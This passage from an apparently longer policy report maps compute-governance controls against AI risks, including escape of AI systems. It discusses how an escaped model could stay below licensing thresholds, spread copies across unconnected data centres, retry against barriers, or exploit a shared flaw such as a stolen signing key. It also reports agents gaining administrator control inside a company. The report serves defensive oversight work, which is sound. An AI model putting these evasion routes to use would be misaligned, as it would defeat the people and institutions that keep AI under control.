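| Export controls | None | None | Partial | None | Direct | Worse | None | Worse |
| Chip registries | None | Partial | Partial | None | Partial | Partial | Partial | Worse |
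| Location verification | None | None | None | None | Partial | Partial | Partial | Worse |
| Inspections | Partial | None | Direct | None | Partial | Partial | None | Worse |
| Factory monitoring | None | None | None | None | Partial | Partial | None | None |
| Off-switches | None | Partial | Partial | None | Partial | Worse | Direct | Worse |
| Approval by several parties | None | None | Partial | None | None | None | Worse | Direct |
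| Whistleblower protection | None | None | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | None | Partial |

Only six of the 112 cells mark a direct control. Resource acquisition, dangerous use and concealment have none, because no single control covers all the ways each can happen.

Nine of the fourteen controls increase the risk of abuse, because each gives an outside authority more information or power. Weight security and internal accounting don't, since the developer operates both.

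### The contested markings

Training thresholds and export controls are legal rules, and neither can detect a violation. They count as direct because most companies obey a law that carries heavy penalties, and because inspectors need a rule to enforce. Before November 2026, export controls would have counted as only partial against diversion. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, so a company barred from buying chips could still rent access to them. The new rule covers remote access, including access through an intermediary, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

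Training thresholds don't count here as a control against escape, because they do nothing to contain a model once it exists. A model that nobody trains can't escape, but by that reasoning thresholds would count as a control against almost every failure.

Metering only partly addresses excess training because someone still has to work out which chips took part in the same run. Inspections address it directly because inspectors can rerun samples of the declared work and check that it accounts for all of a site's chip-hours. Inspections only partly address concealment because inspectors have to know about a site before they can visit it.

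Some controls make concealment easier. A data centre with no outside connection protects weights well, but it also prevents remote checks of where its chips are, and a state can cite security as a reason to keep inspectors out. An off-switch could disable any undeclared chip that contains one, but states that feared it would also be more likely to make their own chips, which would be the hardest for other countries to count.

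Export controls have a similar effect. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls speed up the rival's own chip industry, while lenient ones leave room for evasion. The marking is therefore a judgement about strict controls over many years. In the short term, export controls leave the rival with fewer chips to hide.

Approval by several parties can mean that several governments have to order a shutdown, or that all of them have to sign each licence renewal. The table assumes the first design because it gives owners more protection from a single hostile government.

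### Five plans for halting AI development

Barnett and colleagues set their 35 interventions against governance plans instead of failures. They judge whether each plan requires an intervention, may require it or would merely find it helpful. Two of the five plans are their own:

- The Last-minute Wake-up plan assumes that world leaders act only after AI has caused substantial harm. They would deal with the emergency first and then monitor computing worldwide, either shutting chips off or permitting only verified work.
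- The Chip Production Moratorium would stop factories from making new AI chips. Rival states could easily check this for themselves, and one state might even impose it alone as a last resort. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues expected AI compute to grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, so the plan's value depends on an early start.

The other three come from earlier publications. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues (2024), proposes a response to the risk of extinction that is intended to last at least 20 years and combines national licences, based partly on compute thresholds, with an international treaty.

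Anthony Aguirre's *How to not build AGI*, from Keep the Future Human, proposes two hard caps. One limits the total compute behind any model's output to 10²⁷ FLOP, and the other limits a model's running speed to 10²⁰ operations a second. Features in the chips would support these legal caps, and developers of the riskiest systems would be strictly liable for harm.

The last plan relies mainly on deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state trying to gain a decisive lead in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, with anything from a cyberattack to a physical strike on a data centre. The paper also proposes tracking chips and protecting model weights to keep dangerous AI from terrorists.

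All five plans need substantial control over compute, whether through chip tracking, data centre monitoring or manufacturing limits. Most also depend on limiting access to models, because a model may become impossible to control once it has spread.

Barnett and colleagues grade an intervention's readiness as high if it faces no technological hurdles, medium if it needs significant work, and low if it lacks a working prototype. They grade fifteen interventions high, twelve medium and eight low. Most of the plans rely on at least some low-readiness interventions. The grades cover only technology, so shutting down a chip factory in a way that others can verify is graded high, although few governments would agree to it.

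### Four political settings

Ansari judges how well his 20 mechanisms suit four settings: regulation within one country, an agreement between two states, a treaty with its own verification body, and voluntary action by industry. He rates their feasibility as deployable now, near-term, research stage, or speculative.

Regulation within one country can rely largely on existing methods such as cloud records, workload classification and reporting duties. Ansari also recommends attestation for domestic regulation and describes all of these methods as usable now or soon, but he rates attestation for AI chips as being at the research stage. Two rival states would need checks that don't depend on trust, including location verification and control of the chip supply chain. Voluntary schemes can use only what a company can adopt by itself, such as its own records and its power to close accounts.

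A treaty has the most demanding requirements. Ansari's core mechanisms for one are metering in chips, proof of training, guarantee processors, off-switches, inspections and supply-chain controls. The first four are still at the research stage, which leads to his main finding that the mechanisms most needed for treaties are also the least mature.

This table compares the two sets of readiness ratings for similar controls.

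| Control | Barnett and colleagues | Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre inspections | High | Deployable now |
| Monitoring for new chip factories | High | Deployable now |
| Compute thresholds | High | Deployable now for reporting, research stage for enforcement by chips |
| Tracking of chip sales | High | Near-term for a registry |
| Whistleblowers | High | Not rated |
| Customer identity checks | Not graded | Near-term |
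| Weight security | Medium | Not rated |
| Location verification | Low | Near-term in software, research stage in hardware |
| Chip features that monitor or restrict use | Low | Mostly research stage |
| Approval by several parties | Not graded | Speculative |

The ratings differ most on location verification, partly because Barnett and colleagues graded secure tracking features in hardware, while Ansari rated software methods separately. Nvidia's tracking software for foreign cloud companies suggests that software methods are now closer to use than hardware ones.

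Even given Ansari's finding, a treaty doesn't have to wait for new chips, because inspectors and officials who monitor factories could start now. Scher and colleagues believe that their draft treaty would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, though they admit that the political will is missing and that advances in AI would weaken the treaty. The draft makes up for missing chip features by placing inspectors on site and switching off chips that nobody can check. Better hardware would mainly make verification less intrusive, which might matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to sign.

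Better hardware could also come too late. If work on chip features had begun in April 2026, when Ansari was writing, the features would be widespread between late 2031 and early 2034, based on the development times he cites for metering. He suggests that by about 2032, or about 2036 on a more optimistic view, chip manufacturing might be too dispersed for governments to require such features. These dates are rough scenarios, and governments would have more time if new manufacturing methods take decades to mature, as Barnett expects.

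Neither mapping has a separate column for AI systems as adversaries. That may be why neither has a separate row for internal compute accounting, which matters mainly when the unauthorised user is already inside the company.

### The mismatch of scale

The proposed controls also apply at very different sizes. The figures below are in H100s and use the assumptions from earlier sections. The two speeds from Aguirre's plan assume each chip runs at its peak speed.

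| Case | H100s |
|---|---|
| One copy of a 122-billion-parameter model | 2 |
| Largest cluster that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored | 16 |
| Level above which the November 2026 American rule requires a licence | 750 |
| Speed above which Aguirre would require reports | 1,000 |
| A run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days | 2,900 |
| Aguirre's cap on speed | 100,000 |

A control designed for the largest uses of compute will miss the smallest. An escaped model could run 375 copies on 750 H100s without exceeding the American threshold, and even above it, the rule would apply only if the model's customer account belonged to a barred company. The rule also adds up chips only across what Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as linked data centres, so copies in unconnected data centres wouldn't count towards one total.

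BIS (2026) designed the rule to protect export restrictions, so this isn't a defect in it. Lowering the threshold to two chips wouldn't be a good way to catch escaped models. A provider with 20,000 H100s can have at most 26 customers that each use more than 750 of them, but it could have 10,000 customers with two each. Investigating every one would be expensive, and nearly all would turn out to be lawful.

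Cases that involve little compute therefore need controls that don't depend on a large total, such as weight security, accounting for each job and alerts about unusual spending.

Fixed limits on speed apply to smaller and smaller clusters as chips get faster. Aguirre lists this as a drawback, since his plan would eventually cover even single chips. It helps catch small clusters, but probably not enough. If chips doubled in speed every two years, a cluster at his reporting level would shrink from 1,000 chips to about 180 in five years. Over the same period, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of 243 if it dropped threefold each year.

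### How controls combine

Suppose that the three barriers an escaped model has to get past (the protection around its weights, the checks on renting chips and the attempt to shut it down) each fail 20% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail with a probability of

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or 0.8%. Three barriers that are each unreliable would together be quite good.

But most of that benefit depends on independence. Suppose there is also a 5% chance of a shared flaw that defeats all three barriers at once. The probability that everything fails is then

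0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 ≈ 0.058

or 5.8%, about seven times as high. Adding a fourth barrier with the same shared flaw would reduce this only to 5.2%. Halving the chance of the shared flaw would reduce it to 3.3%. In this example, making the existing barriers more independent would be more useful than adding another one.

An AI system may also be able to try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 0.8% chance of getting past all three barriers, 100 attempts would have a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. The 0.8% figure is reassuring only if someone notices an early failed attempt and stops the system from trying again.

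The calculation also works only for barriers that could each stop the adversary alone, but many controls depend on one another. Al Ramiah and colleagues sort eleven mechanisms into technical controls, tracking and regulation, and compare the three groups to the legs of a tripod, which is liable to collapse if one is missing. If each group worked 80% of the time and the system needed all three, it would work only 51% of the time.

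Most of the partial markings describe controls that depend on other controls. To recover smuggled chips, for example, an authority needs an accurate registry, a check that reveals the missing chips, and officials willing to act. A second way to detect missing chips would make recovery more reliable, but adding another step that has to succeed would make it less reliable, even if the regime looked more thorough.

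### What the controls have in common

More controls depend on knowing where the chips are than on anything else. Barnett and colleagues point out that an authority can't inspect hardware or shut it down without this information. They want international tracking to begin soon because it will become harder the longer governments wait.

Adding a location function to the chips would be only part of the work. Hendrycks and colleagues describe doing this through a firmware update as a well-defined technical problem. They contrast it with open-ended tasks such as enforcing export controls, reporting suspicious shipments to allies and verifying that owners have decommissioned obsolete chips. Without that last check, an owner could report working chips as scrap and move them to a secret site.

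Customer checks, export controls and registries all depend on knowing who really owns a company, so a convincing front company could get past all three. Location verification, off-switches and many forms of metering rely on secret keys or on the manufacturer's firmware, so one stolen signing key might defeat several of them at once.

Inside an AI company, weight security, usage monitoring and compute accounting may all run on the same network, so agents that gained administrator control, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, could weaken all three. This is another reason to keep some safeguards, such as the limit on outgoing data, where agents can't reach them.

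### The smallest useful sets

Hendrycks and colleagues divide the threats into rival states, rogue actors such as terrorists, and uncontrolled AI systems. The sets of controls below cover an AI system, a firm and a state. They are again this report's own judgement, and each includes only the essential controls, though others would help.

To control an AI system, its developer needs weight security, monitoring of what its agents do, internal compute accounting and a way to cut the power by hand. Monitoring covers harm the system could do without an unauthorised copy of itself, such as attacking another company from approved chips. The developer could introduce basic versions of all four controls without new accelerators or a treaty. Light identity checks on all accelerator rentals would be the most useful addition, since they would slow down a model that escaped anyway. These controls can't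 contain a model once its weights are published, so developers would have to test for dangerous abilities before publication and withhold the weights if they found any.

When the developer is a firm, the regulator needs a training threshold with serious penalties, customer identity checks that providers can compare with one another, and inspectors who can rerun samples of training at companies that own their chips. The identity checks make it harder to split a run among providers, and the inspections cover developers that don't use a provider. Keeping chips from barred foreign firms also requires export controls. Whistleblower protection isn't essential, but it costs little and could expose false records that an inspector would miss.

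To detect a state that is secretly training a model, other governments need factory monitoring, a chip registry, inspections of declared sites, and informants or intelligence agencies that can find undeclared ones. They also need to protect the weights of models developed at home, because stealing a finished model may be easier than training one in secret. Off-switches are not on this list because many states would probably refuse chips that a foreign government could disable. Without off-switches, there is also much less need for approval by several parties.

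Without off-switches, governments need another way to stop a state that ignores the inspectors. Economic pressure may be too slow if the training run will finish within weeks. Hendrycks and colleagues think data centres are easy enough to sabotage that the leading AI powers already deter one another. To keep this deterrence stable, they want states to make clear how they would escalate, make their data centres more transparent, and build them far from cities. Sabotage is still an act of aggression that could start a war, and it requires a known target. Like satellite searches, these measures are therefore much better suited to enforcing a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP than one of 10²⁴ FLOP.
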